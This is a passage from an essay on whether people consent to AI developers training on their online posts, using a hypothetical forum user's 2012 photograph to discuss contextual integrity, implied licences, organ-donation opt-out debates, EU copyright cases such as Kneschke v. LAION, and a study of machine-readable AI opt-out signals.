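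Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), lists five features that a full description of any flow of information must specify. The last, the transmission principle, is the condition on which the information passes from one party to another. The five features for Ana's photograph are given below, assuming that her forum had the usual norms.

| Feature | On the forum in 2012 | In training in 2026 |
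|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | Ana | The forum's server, responding to a crawler |
| Recipient | Home cooks and passing readers | A company that builds image models |
| Type of information | Her face, her kitchen and a cake | The same picture, as one training example among billions |
| Transmission principle | Look, save, and give credit if you repost it | None that Ana or the other members set |

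Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), describes applying the theory to a new technology by finding the existing setting that most resembles the new one and comparing the new flow of information with that setting's norms. A flow that departs from those norms is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves the setting's purposes or wider moral and political values. Training departs from the forum's norms because the recipient and the conditions have both changed. It might serve the forum's purposes slightly, since a cook could use an image model to illustrate a recipe. The developer could better argue that image models benefit society in general, but it would have to show that this benefit outweighs people's interest in deciding where their pictures go.

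Contextual integrity is not a theory of consent, because under it agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flow of information to be appropriate. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that asking people to read a notice and agree is a flawed method, because they cannot understand all the relevant facts when they have to choose. But her theory can fill the gap Woodard finds in Dougherty's. Both sides can reasonably be expected to accept the norms of a setting as evidence, because both could have known them.

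They first have to agree on what the setting is. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies should use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which people provided it. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, shows how companies interpreted "context" to suit themselves. Some identified it with a technology, and others with their own business models, a definition under which nearly anything a company does respects the context. AT&T praised the power to use content "in ways that were not expected or understood when they were collected". Crawlers were a normal part of Ana's context if it was "the web", but if it was home cooks swapping recipes, crawlers were welcome mainly because they helped other cooks find the thread. Nissenbaum argues for defining context in this second way, by social domains such as health or education.

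A similar idea appears in a proposal for US state privacy laws, many of which exempt publicly available data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large dataset taken from the web, recommends allowing such data to be used only for purposes compatible with the context in which people disclosed it. Legislators would not presume that AI training is compatible unless the person had specifically consented.

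### Changing norms and the problem of vetoes

One objection is that people cannot expect to veto every new technology. Nobody who put up a web page in 1993 had agreed to let Google index it, because Google did not exist yet. Software that describes photographs aloud to blind readers became common only after Ana posted hers, and it would be absurd for her to say that the software needed her permission to describe them.

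Contextual integrity can accommodate this example because the software lets a blind visitor do what sighted visitors were already doing, so the recipient and purpose stay much the same. O'Neill, who extends Nissenbaum's theory from privacy to other values, also argues that the theory can be used to balance caution against the need for change. And Ana wants one developer to leave out one photograph, which is not a veto on image models. If millions of people asked the same, models might get worse, which could be a reason to override their wishes but not to think that they had agreed.

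Critics object to the theory's reliance on existing norms for two opposite reasons. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that the theory cannot be used to assess technologies that severely disrupt the practices its norms come from. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that the theory gives no grounds for objecting to a practice once it has become normal. Posting videos of oneself is now usual, and the paper's example is someone later using such videos to make deepfake pornography of the people who posted them.

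This second criticism makes it important to decide which year's norms apply. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, notes that norms are always changing and that an analysis captures them at one moment. If the norms of 2026 governed Ana's photograph, developers could make training on old pictures acceptable just by doing it for long enough. The norms of 2012 should determine at least the scope of her consent, because she and her readers relied on them when she posted.

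Diamantis worries that if judges adopted the theory, they would have to choose which older setting a new technology resembles, and companies could pay for persuasive comparisons. A developer would compare its model to an art student walking round a gallery, whereas Ana's lawyer might compare it to a picture agency that never pays its photographers. Diamantis predicts that companies would win more often over time, because they appear in court repeatedly and have more money. No court has adopted the theory, so this is a forecast, but the theory does leave room for such competing comparisons.

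### From search engines to generated pictures

Under US copyright law, a court can infer from an owner's behaviour that they gave unwritten permission to use a work, which is called an implied licence. The traditional test, from *Effects Associates v. Cohen* (1990), a case about film footage made to order, is whether one person requested a work, another made and delivered it, and the maker intended the requester to copy and distribute it. Nobody requests most of what people put online, so courts have increasingly looked at the parties' conduct as a whole instead.

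The leading online case is *Field v. Google* (2006). Google stored copies of web pages and showed them to searchers through a "cached" link. Blake Field, who had published his writing on his own website, sued for copyright infringement. Site owners could prevent caching by adding a "no-archive" tag to a page. Field knew this and chose not to add one. The court held that Google had reasonably interpreted his choice as permission, noting that the tag was a well-known industry standard and that Google could not practically contact every site owner. The court also found that Field had set out to manufacture a claim.

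Pomerantz's *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI* (2025) follows the idea through later cases. In *Parker v. Yahoo!* (2008), another author lost because he, too, had known how to stop search engines from caching his work and had not done so. But in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a company that copied excerpts from news articles for paying clients could not rely on the publisher's failure to block its crawler. The judge thought it unfair to make every copyright owner take steps against copying, and Meltwater had reserved the right to ignore some blocking instructions. In *MidlevelU v. ACI* (2021), a company republished articles that a blog had offered through a feed for readers' software to collect. The court refused to infer a licence, reasoning that permission for one kind of access doesn't imply permission for another.

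Pomerantz draws two conditions from these cases. Industry practice must make clear to owners that doing nothing may count as permission, and the owner must have known how to prevent the use and chosen not to. Pomerantz therefore suggests that if signals refusing AI training become standard, courts may soon treat their absence as a licence to train. Ana's photograph would have met neither condition in 2012, when no such signal existed. The argument applies better to what she has left online since then, although on most forums the site owner controls those signals and ordinary members do not.

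Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, ask how far an implied licence extends at each stage of building and using a model. Someone who puts a photograph online lets others copy it to view it on the page, but does not let a newspaper print it. A training dataset looks broadly like the archives that courts have already allowed. Training itself is "a little harder" to fit within the licence, because it is a new use that did not exist when people put much of the material online. Lee and colleagues compare training to Google's scanning of library books. Most of those books came out before book scanning existed, so it is hard to say that their authors consented to scanning by publishing.

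Generating new pictures is "harder still" to justify by an implied licence, which depends on the owner's consent, because many copyright owners strongly object to it. Ana also gets less in return, since a search engine sends readers to her page, while an image model can produce a picture of a plum cake for someone who will never visit it. Lee and colleagues think that a court inclined to allow generation should rely on fair use, which applies whether or not the owner agrees. They add that voluntary publication can still help a fair-use defence, so Ana's public post may matter legally even if it gave the developer no licence.

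Pomerantz is more optimistic about implied licences than Lee and colleagues are, but their arguments are compatible. Lee and colleagues mostly address what people permitted when they uploaded their work, while Pomerantz predicts what staying silent may come to mean once everyone knows how to refuse.

### Old contracts and new media

Judges have more experience with written permissions that predate the technology in dispute. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky let Disney use *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* for $6,000. Disney released the film on video in 1991, and Stravinsky's publisher sued. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), a federal appeals court decided that the licence, which allowed Disney to record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for the film, covered video. The court held that anyone who wants an exception to broad wording should negotiate for it.

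*Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001) reached the opposite result. Authors including Kurt Vonnegut and William Styron had given Random House the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". Decades later they licensed electronic editions to Rosetta, a new company. The judge refused Random House's request for an order stopping the sales, finding that the contracts probably did not cover ebooks. An appeals court upheld the refusal the next year.

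In both cases, the judges decided by asking what the words of the contract, read in context, most reasonably conveyed, not whether the authors had imagined the new technology. This is close to Dougherty's approach. The developer would cite *Boosey* if Ana's terms let the forum use posts "in any media now known or later developed", while Ana would cite *Rosetta* if they only let the forum display her posts.

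The comparison with *Boosey* is limited because Stravinsky could bargain over the words and Disney paid him, while Ana could only accept the forum's terms or go elsewhere. It therefore seems unfair to blame her for not negotiating an exception. The court also avoided the hardest question, whether permission covers uses that nobody could have foreseen, because Disney showed that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939. The developer could similarly point out that researchers in 2012 were already training programs to recognise objects in photographs from the web. A specialist might have foreseen image models from that work, but a home cook had no reason to.

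A licence given to one company does not necessarily cover others. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the photographer Daniel Morel posted pictures through Twitter, and the news agency Agence France-Presse distributed them. The agency argued that Twitter's terms gave it permission. A court disagreed, because the licence Morel had given Twitter did not extend to other publishers who downloaded his pictures. Likewise, a developer that only crawled Ana's forum cannot rely on rights she gave the forum, unless the forum was entitled to pass them on and did so. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, criticises obtaining training rights through consumer terms at all. It proposes that US states use consumer protection law to make companies ask users to opt in.

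### Agreeing to uses nobody can name yet

Medical researchers often need permission for studies that they cannot yet describe. A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data for years, and scientists think of new questions during that time. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, agreement to a wide range of future research within stated limits. The approximately 500,000 people who joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010 gave broad consent to health-related research without seeing a list of projects. Scientists must apply to use the data, and participants may withdraw at any time, although withdrawing cannot undo finished research.

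Broad consent shows that people can agree to uses nobody has invented yet, so Ana's consent doesn't exclude image models just because they are new. But a biobank volunteer knows she is agreeing to unknown uses, whereas Ana agreed to some familiar uses and did not know there was anything else to decide. A developer could now ask people for something like broad consent, describing the kinds of model it might build and giving them some way to withdraw, but it can't presume that kind of consent for a photograph from 2012.

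Even broadly worded consent has limits. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe with high rates of diabetes. The consent form referred generally to medical and behavioural disorders, but tribe members understood the project to be about diabetes. When they learned that scientists had also used their blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, they sued. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. The settlement did not decide whose interpretation was correct. But if the researchers knew what the tribe members had understood, they had evidence beyond the form of what the members had agreed to.

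US rules for federally funded research, revised in 2017, address this problem by limiting broad consent to the types of research a reasonable person would expect it to permit. Biobanks also usually have a committee that can turn a project down, but there is no such committee for old forum posts. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes one hypothetical way to fill this gap, in which a data protection authority convenes an assembly to consider training on photographs that people have uploaded. The organisers would have to take into consideration people who appear in the photographs but have no account. Such an assembly might set fair conditions for training, but like a forum poll, it could not consent on Ana's behalf.

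### Permission to train and permission to generate

Even if Ana had expressly agreed to training, she might object if the model produced a picture of her advertising diet pills. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can consent to the use of their data for training but cannot meaningfully consent to everything a model may later produce from it. They describe a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobook narration. The resulting model could also make her voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible because nobody could list all the possible outputs in advance.

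The voice actor's consent to narration can be valid even if she cannot predict everything the model will produce. If you lend a friend your car, you cannot list every trip she might make, but your consent covers a drive to the beach and not a bank robbery. Likewise, the voice actor's agreement covers a novel that nobody has written yet, but not a political endorsement, because nothing about agreeing to narrate audiobooks suggests that she meant to permit one. The company therefore cannot treat her permission to build the model as permission for whatever the model can do.

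Their point about withdrawal is harder to answer. Deleting a photograph after training doesn't undo its effect on the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and methods for making a model "unlearn" particular examples are hard to apply at scale. Developers also use the outputs of one model to train the next, so the photograph's influence can pass to later models. A person who gives broad consent to a biobank can stop most later uses of her blood, but someone who consents to training may be unable to undo much of it. That is a reason to require clearer evidence before concluding that a person agreed to training.

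Consent to outputs also matters more when the person's contribution is recognisable in them. If a company builds a synthetic voice from one actor's recordings, listeners will recognise her in everything it produces. Ana's photograph is one of billions, and most of the model's pictures of cakes will look nothing like hers. Her objection to outputs is strongest if the model reproduces her photograph or her face.

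In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose checking permission when someone uses a model as well as when a developer trains it. They work at Sony AI, part of a group that owns a large music business. In their design, artists and other rights holders record in a registry what they allow, for which purposes and for how long. When a user makes a request, one software agent identifies any particular work or person it refers to, and another checks the request against the conditions in the registry. The system refuses any request that refers to a work or person missing from the registry. Rights holders can change or withdraw their permission, and could be paid each time someone uses their work.

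Their case study is a request to create a song from Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. The conditions come from a real pilot scheme in which Grimes let people use her voice. In the example, she lets users combine her voice with their own original material, but has not permitted anyone to use it to transform another artist's song. The system therefore refuses the request. It would refuse anyway, because "Rolling in the Deep" is not in the registry. It then suggests changes to the request, such as uploading a song of the user's own.

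This would solve much of the voice actor's problem, because she could allow audiobooks and forbid endorsements without having to predict every sentence. Hutiri and colleagues have not shown how accurately such a system would work, and they acknowledge that users may try to trick it and that a song's owners may disagree. The system would do less for Ana, because a request for "a home cook holding a plum cake" names nobody. There is no entry to look up, even if her photograph helped train the model to make such pictures. Hutiri and colleagues accept that their method cannot obtain consent for generic requests like this one. Ana could refuse that use of her photograph only before the model was trained.

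## Opt-out rules and what silence shows

Because training is so hard to undo, Ana's best chance to refuse comes before it starts. Developers often give people that chance through an opt-out, in which the use goes ahead unless the person acts to stop it. A developer who relies on an opt-out presumes Ana's consent. Doctors and philosophers have argued about such rules for decades, mainly over organ donation after death.

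### Two kinds of mistake

Under an opt-in system, people register if they want to donate their organs after death. An opt-out system counts everyone as a donor except those who register a refusal. Austria, France, Poland and Spain all have opt-out laws. The main objection to these laws is that some people who don't want to donate never register a refusal, and surgeons may take their organs anyway.

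The philosopher Michael Gill, in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, treats this as the most important objection but still prefers opt-out to the American opt-in system. As MacKay explains in *Opt-out and consent*, Gill's argument distinguishes two models of respect for a person's autonomy. On the non-interference model, nobody may interfere with her body without her explicit permission. On the respect-for-wishes model, others should treat her body as she wants them to. Gill accepts the non-interference model for people who can decide for themselves. He argues that it can't apply to the brain-dead, because we have to do something with their bodies and most of them never explicitly authorised anything, so we should follow their wishes instead. The best policy is then the one that leads to the fewest mistakes about people's wishes. Gill concludes that this is opt-out, since most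 people would like to donate.

Suppose that of 1,000 people, 600 are willing to donate and 400 are not, and that a fifth of the people in each group will act to change a default they disagree with. Under opt-out, 80 of the 400 unwilling people refuse, and the system counts the other 320 as donors against their wishes. Under opt-in, 120 of the 600 willing people sign up, and the system leaves out the other 480. If only 400 people are willing, opt-out wrongly counts 480 people as donors, and opt-in leaves out 320 willing people.

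| Willing people out of 1,000 | Opt-out: used against their wishes | Opt-in: willing but left out |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 320 | 480 |
| 400 | 480 | 320 |

In general, if *w* is the share of willing people and *a* is the share who act against a default they dislike, opt-out is wrong for (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*) of the population and opt-in is wrong for *w*(1 − *a*). Both contain the factor (1 − *a*), so the better default on Gill's measure is the one the majority prefers. This can change if one group is more likely to act than the other. If half of the 600 willing people would sign up under opt-in, but only a fifth of the unwilling would opt out, opt-in results in 300 mistakes and opt-out in 320.

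The example also shows how little we can learn from silence. Under opt-out, 920 people do nothing, and 600 of them (about 65%) are willing, which is only slightly more than the 60% we would have guessed before looking at what anyone did. Under opt-in, 880 people do nothing, and 480 of them (about 55%) are willing. A post on a BMJ blog raises the worry that, under opt-out, a name on the register shows only that the person never opted out, so medical teams may know less about who wanted to donate.

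### Whether the mistakes are equally bad

Gill's count gives the same weight to using an unwilling person and leaving out a willing one. Critics reply that taking something without permission is worse than failing to take it. A surgeon who removes a kidney from someone who wanted to keep it violates that person's right to decide. Leaving a willing donor's kidney alone disappoints the donor but violates no right, because she had no right to make anyone accept it. Sunstein argues more generally in *Autonomy by Default* that defaults do not harm autonomy merely by being defaults, but they do when they take away people's rights or interests without explicit consent.

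We could include this in the count by treating each wrongful use as equal to *k* wrongful omissions. With 600 willing people, opt-out is better only if 320*k* is less than 480, so *k* must be below 1.5. Anyone who thinks a wrongful use is twice as bad should prefer opt-in, even though most people are willing. And someone who believes that rights limit what we may do to people, even to reduce the total number of mistakes, won't accept any value of *k*.

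Gill can answer that the extra weight given to wrongly taking organs comes from the non-interference model, which he has already rejected for the brain-dead. The dispute is therefore about what rights people keep over their bodies after death. Better figures on willingness to donate would show which default makes fewer mistakes, and how much worse a wrongful taking would have to be than a missed donation to reverse the result, but they would not resolve that dispute.

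A developer cannot simply apply Gill's argument to Ana, because she is alive and can decide for herself. Gill applies the non-interference model to people like her, although he was writing about bodies, not recipes. The developer would need to argue separately that data is different, perhaps because using a copy of a post leaves the original where it was. That is plausible for a public recipe, but less so for a private message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) recommends that messaging services generally keep AI assistants off until the user opts in, if their encryption lets only senders and recipients read messages.

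### What a default does to people's answers

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested the effect of defaults in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. One group read that residents were not donors unless they opted in, another read that residents were donors unless they opted out, and a third had to choose without a default.

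| What people read | Share who ended up as donors |
|---|---|
| Not a donor unless you change it | 42% |
| A donor unless you change it | 82% |
| No default, choose one | 79% |

On the face of it, these figures support Gill. Most people who had to choose were willing, and the opt-out group came much closer to that result than the opt-in group did. Unwilling people also seem to have been readier to act than willing ones. About 21% refused when they had to choose and 18% refused under opt-out, so nearly all the unwilling seem to have opted out, while only about half of the willing opted in. But each group had only around fifty members, so a difference of three percentage points is one or two people.

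The experiment also raises a problem for the count, which assumes that people already have settled wishes. Craig McKenzie and colleagues found in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006) that people treat a default as a hint about what policymakers recommend. If some participants had no view and followed the hint, the default helped create the preference it appeared to reflect. The same could happen to Ana if her assistant opened with the "help improve our models" box already ticked.

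Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2023) repeated Johnson and Goldstein's experiment with a much larger sample and found the effect again. But they found no effect when they adapted the wording of another well-known default experiment to organ donation. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 default studies, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had a substantial effect on average, though its size varied widely from study to study. So defaults often change people's answers, but we can't assume that every default will do so by 40 percentage points.

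It is less clear that defaults save lives. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and reported consent rates of 4% to 28% under opt-in, against 86% to nearly 100% under opt-out. The opt-out figures count everyone who had not refused as consenting. Actual donation differed far less, and Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out increased it by about 16%. Adnan Sharif and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in donation from the dead, and Mirjam Dallacker, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2024) found no increase in five countries that had switched to opt-out. Hospitals still need staff who can identify donors, and in many opt-out countries doctors ask the family anyway.

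Orentlicher describes presumed consent to organ donation in the United States as caught in a "Catch-22", because no version that the public would accept could have ended the organ shortage. An AI developer faces a similar tension. If it advertises its opt-out more widely and makes refusing easier, it can infer more from silence, but more people may opt out.

### Whether not opting out can be consent

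The philosopher Ben Saunders thinks an opt-out system need not presume consent. As MacKay explains, Saunders argues that people who do not opt out actually consent by their silence if the government has clearly communicated that it will interpret silence as consent and if opting out is not unreasonably burdensome. Saunders believes most existing opt-out systems meet both conditions. If he is right, these systems rely on tacit consent, like that of the board members who let Chairman Jones move their meeting.

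MacKay agrees that silence can be consent, but only if people understand that it will count as a yes, a condition close to one of Simmons's. MacKay imagines Peter, an Austrian who saw some government advertisements about organ donation but didn't pay enough attention to learn that he was a donor by default. After an accident leaves him brain-dead, doctors lawfully remove his organs. Saunders replies to such cases that ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay answers that this principle settles whether someone has committed a legal wrong but doesn't show that Peter authorised anything.

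Peter may be typical. MacKay cites a Eurobarometer survey in which only 28% of Europeans knew their country's rules on donation and transplantation. In the opt-out countries he lists, the figure ranged from 19% in Austria to 36% in Italy, with Spain at 21%. Saunders could use Edward's point about the board member who stopped listening to argue that Peter should have paid attention. But listening was part of the board member's job, and Peter had no comparable duty to study government advertisements. Under MacKay's condition, the silence of Austrians who know the rule and are content with it may well be consent, but the register doesn't show who they are.

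MacKay leaves open whether governments should keep opt-out rules, since the benefits may outweigh the lack of consent. But he argues that respect for autonomy requires asking people in advance when asking isn't unreasonably burdensome, the decision may actually arise, and the choice is likely to matter to them. In one of his examples, a surgeon knows that a patient may need a blood transfusion while unconscious. Some people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood, so he should ask her before he operates, even if most patients would say yes.

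The developer of Ana's assistant is in much the same position as this surgeon, because it can easily put a question on her screen. A company that crawled her old forum may have no way to reach her. The difficulty of reaching her might excuse that company from asking, but her silence still doesn't show whether she consents.

### Silence in EU law

EU copyright law has an opt-out rule for the kind of copying that AI developers do. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns). This permission does not apply if the copyright owner has "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations.

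Article 4 gives developers a permission that owners can withdraw. Strictly, it doesn't presume that anyone consents. For an owner who does nothing, the practical result is the same as under an opt-out rule that presumes consent, but a developer who relies on Article 4 has no reason to claim that the owner agreed.

The rule also leaves open how an owner must opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares five national versions. German law recognises only machine-readable reservations for works online, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law doesn't require any particular form. Courts differ too. An Amsterdam court ruled that a publisher had not done enough by blocking only certain AI crawlers, whereas a Budapest appeal court accepted a robots.txt file as a valid objection to a search engine's indexing.

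The German case *Kneschke v. LAION* shows what can happen when a refusal is in the wrong form. LAION, a non-profit association, built a free dataset of nearly six billion image-caption pairs for AI training. It downloaded pictures, checked whether each matched its caption, and kept the web address and caption of those that did. In 2021 it downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website, whose terms forbade access by bots and similar software. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement.

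Kneschke lost in Hamburg's regional court in 2024 and in its higher regional court on 10 December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the appeal judges let LAION rely on the exception for scientific research, which gives owners no right to opt out. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* notes that they also relied on the general mining exception. The agency's terms mattered under that exception because it lets owners opt out. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the judges found a reservation in plain language insufficient. The lower court had suggested that plain language might count as machine-readable.

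The photographer's agency had refused in words any human visitor could understand, but under the general exception the appeal court treated the photograph as if nobody had objected. If Ana had written "not for AI" under her plum cake, a developer in Germany might also be free to ignore it. People who have openly refused can therefore still count as silent under an opt-out rule.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge confirmed that downloading a photograph is copying, which leaves the question of whether an exception covered it. The judge also reportedly said that the court must refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for the German court's decision.

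The Luxembourg court may not settle these questions soon in its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised it not to answer the two questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Szpunar discusses training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), Schrepel objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. Schrepel proposes judging any such relationship by whether the weaker side has an effective way to say no.

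Data protection law treats silence differently. The GDPR defines consent as an affirmative act, so its recitals, which explain the law's provisions, rule out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity". The Court of Justice applied this rule in *Planet49* (2019), where a lottery website had ticked the box for advertising cookies in advance. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because the user may not have read the text beside it.

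Meta avoids this rule by relying on legitimate interests instead of consent when it trains AI on the public posts of adults in the EU. People then have a right to object, and an organisation that receives an objection must stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes how this worked in October 2026. Users in the UK and EU went to Meta's privacy centre and filled in a form asking why they objected. Some then received an email approving their objection. The option did not appear for Cole in the United States, and when Cole used software to appear to be in London or Belgium, the form returned an error.

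Suppose Ana lives in Spain, has a Facebook account and never fills in the opt-out form. Meta may be allowed to train on her public posts, but she hasn't consented under the GDPR's definition. If she moved to the United States and opened a new account, her silence would show even less, because she would have no such form to fill in.

### Who sets the signal

Machine-readable signals seem to avoid some of these problems, because a website can state its refusal in a form that every crawler can read. There are three main ways. The oldest is the robots.txt file, which can ask crawlers by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to stay away. A newer system called Content Signals adds a line to that file, such as "ai-train=no". The TDM Reservation Protocol puts a reservation of rights in a separate file or in a page's technical data. All three are requests that a crawler can ignore.

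Lawenda, a researcher at a computing centre in Poznań, wanted to know who sets these signals. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training data, and reached 3,445,751 sites. To check what the lists left out, Lawenda also randomly sampled 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry's complete list and reached 7,787 of them.

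A site counted as opting out if it named and fully blocked at least one generative AI crawler, carried a signal against AI training, or stated a refusal in certain text files. Blocking all crawlers did not count, because it names no AI use. Lawenda then compared each file with the standard files of web platforms and hosting companies, to separate four sources of opt-outs:

- a platform's default, which stays on unless the owner changes it
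- a platform's option, which the owner has to switch on
- a file that is identical on several sites, probably copied or generated by shared software
- a file found on one site only.

As a check, a language model without access to the results labelled 300 sites as opting out or not, and its labels matched the classification for 299 of them.

Only 45,837 of the listed sites opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults set 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% elsewhere. Very few sites opted out in plain language alone, so the dispute in *Kneschke* affects a small share of online refusals. In Germany, counting refusals that appear only in terms of service would add about 5% to the total.

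Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from one company, Shoptet, whose software runs online shops. Its default template permits search and refuses training. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. So many shopkeepers are unlikely to have independently changed their minds about AI within a few weeks. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

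| Platform | How its opt-out works | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On by default | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On by default | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare (managed robots.txt) | Owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Owner switches it on | 0.19% |

This resembles Johnson and Goldstein's result on a much larger scale, but it isn't an experiment, and people who run shops may care more about AI crawlers than people who use Squarespace for a personal page. The sudden change at Shoptet is better evidence that the default matters, because the same shops went from having no signal to refusing. When Lawenda accounted for platforms in statistical models, Germany's gap with the Czech Republic shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and its gap with Slovakia from 2.36 to 0.38. Someone who knew only the national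 rates might have concluded that Czechs dislike AI training more than Germans do, when most of the difference came from which software they used.

The way researchers find websites also distorts the count. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its archive or on lists made from it. In the Slovak registry sample, 2.94% of the sites on Common Crawl's list opted out, compared with 4.78% of those missing from it. The rate for the whole sample was 4.30%, so the rate on the list was about a third too low. When Lawenda excluded opt-outs that named Common Crawl's crawler, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The list also overrepresented platform defaults, which accounted for 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but 30% in the registry sample. Files found on only one site made up 47% of opt-outs in the registry sample, but site owners did not write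 all of these themselves, since 43% of such files on the lists looked machine-generated.

Sites in a ranking of the most visited domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. Among German sites in the top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. The owners of popular sites may have more valuable content, or they may have staff who know what a crawler is. Lawenda did not survey owners, so the study can't show which explanation is right or how many Shoptet customers know about their setting.

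Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent", but a shopkeeper who never saw the setting has not delegated anything to Shoptet. The signal records Shoptet's choice, and it also records the shopkeeper's only if she knew about the setting and decided to leave it alone. The Hamburg appeal court was willing to attribute the picture agency's reservation to Kneschke, but the agency was acting under a contract with him. Whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision is still legally open.

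A developer that needs consent shouldn't ignore a refusal just because nobody chose it, since consent requires the owner to do something and refusal does not. A shopkeeper who has never thought about AI training hasn't agreed to it, whatever her robots.txt file contains. Shoptet's "no" doesn't change her position, whereas a default "yes" would give away a permission that was hers to give. The developer has a better argument under Article 4, which already lets it copy her pages unless she reserves her rights, so it can question whether she really did. Owners can also lose from a refusal made on their behalf, for example if a platform blocks the crawlers that AI assistants use to find shops.

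A missing signal is equally weak evidence of what an owner wants. Pomerantz suggested that courts may come to treat the absence of a signal as permission, provided that owners knew how to refuse and chose not to. But almost no Squarespace customer uses its setting, while nearly every IdoSell shop carries a refusal, and their owners' opinions are unlikely to differ that much. Ana has even less say, because a hosting company may have written her forum's robots.txt file.

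Lawenda describes three designs for platforms. A default opt-out with a clear notice protects the most sites. Having no default leaves the choice to owners, most of whom will do nothing. A platform can also ask people when they sign up. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked customers with new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Only this last design makes the owner give an answer. On a forum like Ana's, the members would also need to be asked.

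## Hypothetical consent: whether "they would have agreed" changes anything

A developer who has neither explicit nor tacit consent from Ana may still argue that she would have agreed if asked. People often reason this way, as when a neighbour brings in your washing because it has started to rain, or a doctor gives blood to an unconscious stranger. Political philosophers also use this reasoning to defend the authority of governments.

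### Dworkin's objection and Stark's reply

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that just principles are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or religion. Ronald Dworkin objected that nobody had actually chosen them. He considered a hypothetical contract "no contract at all" rather than a weaker version of a real one.

Dworkin compares hypothetical consent to a game, and Stark, in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, fills in the details with the card game Hearts. Suppose Ana plays a heart on the first trick. Her opponent tells her to take it back, because they would both have agreed to ban this if they had discussed it before the deal. He may be right about what they would have agreed, but Ana can still leave her card on the table because they never made the rule.

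Dworkin also thinks hypothetical agreement is redundant. There must be some reason Ana would have accepted the rule, perhaps that it makes the game fairer. Her opponent can give her that reason directly, and telling her that she would have agreed then adds nothing to his case.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that hypothetical agreements do not bind anyone. If a man weeds my garden without asking and then demands $25, I owe him nothing, even if I would have accepted that price beforehand. A real agreement would have entitled him to make me pay. An appeal to consent can therefore justify enforcing a rule only if people actually consented.

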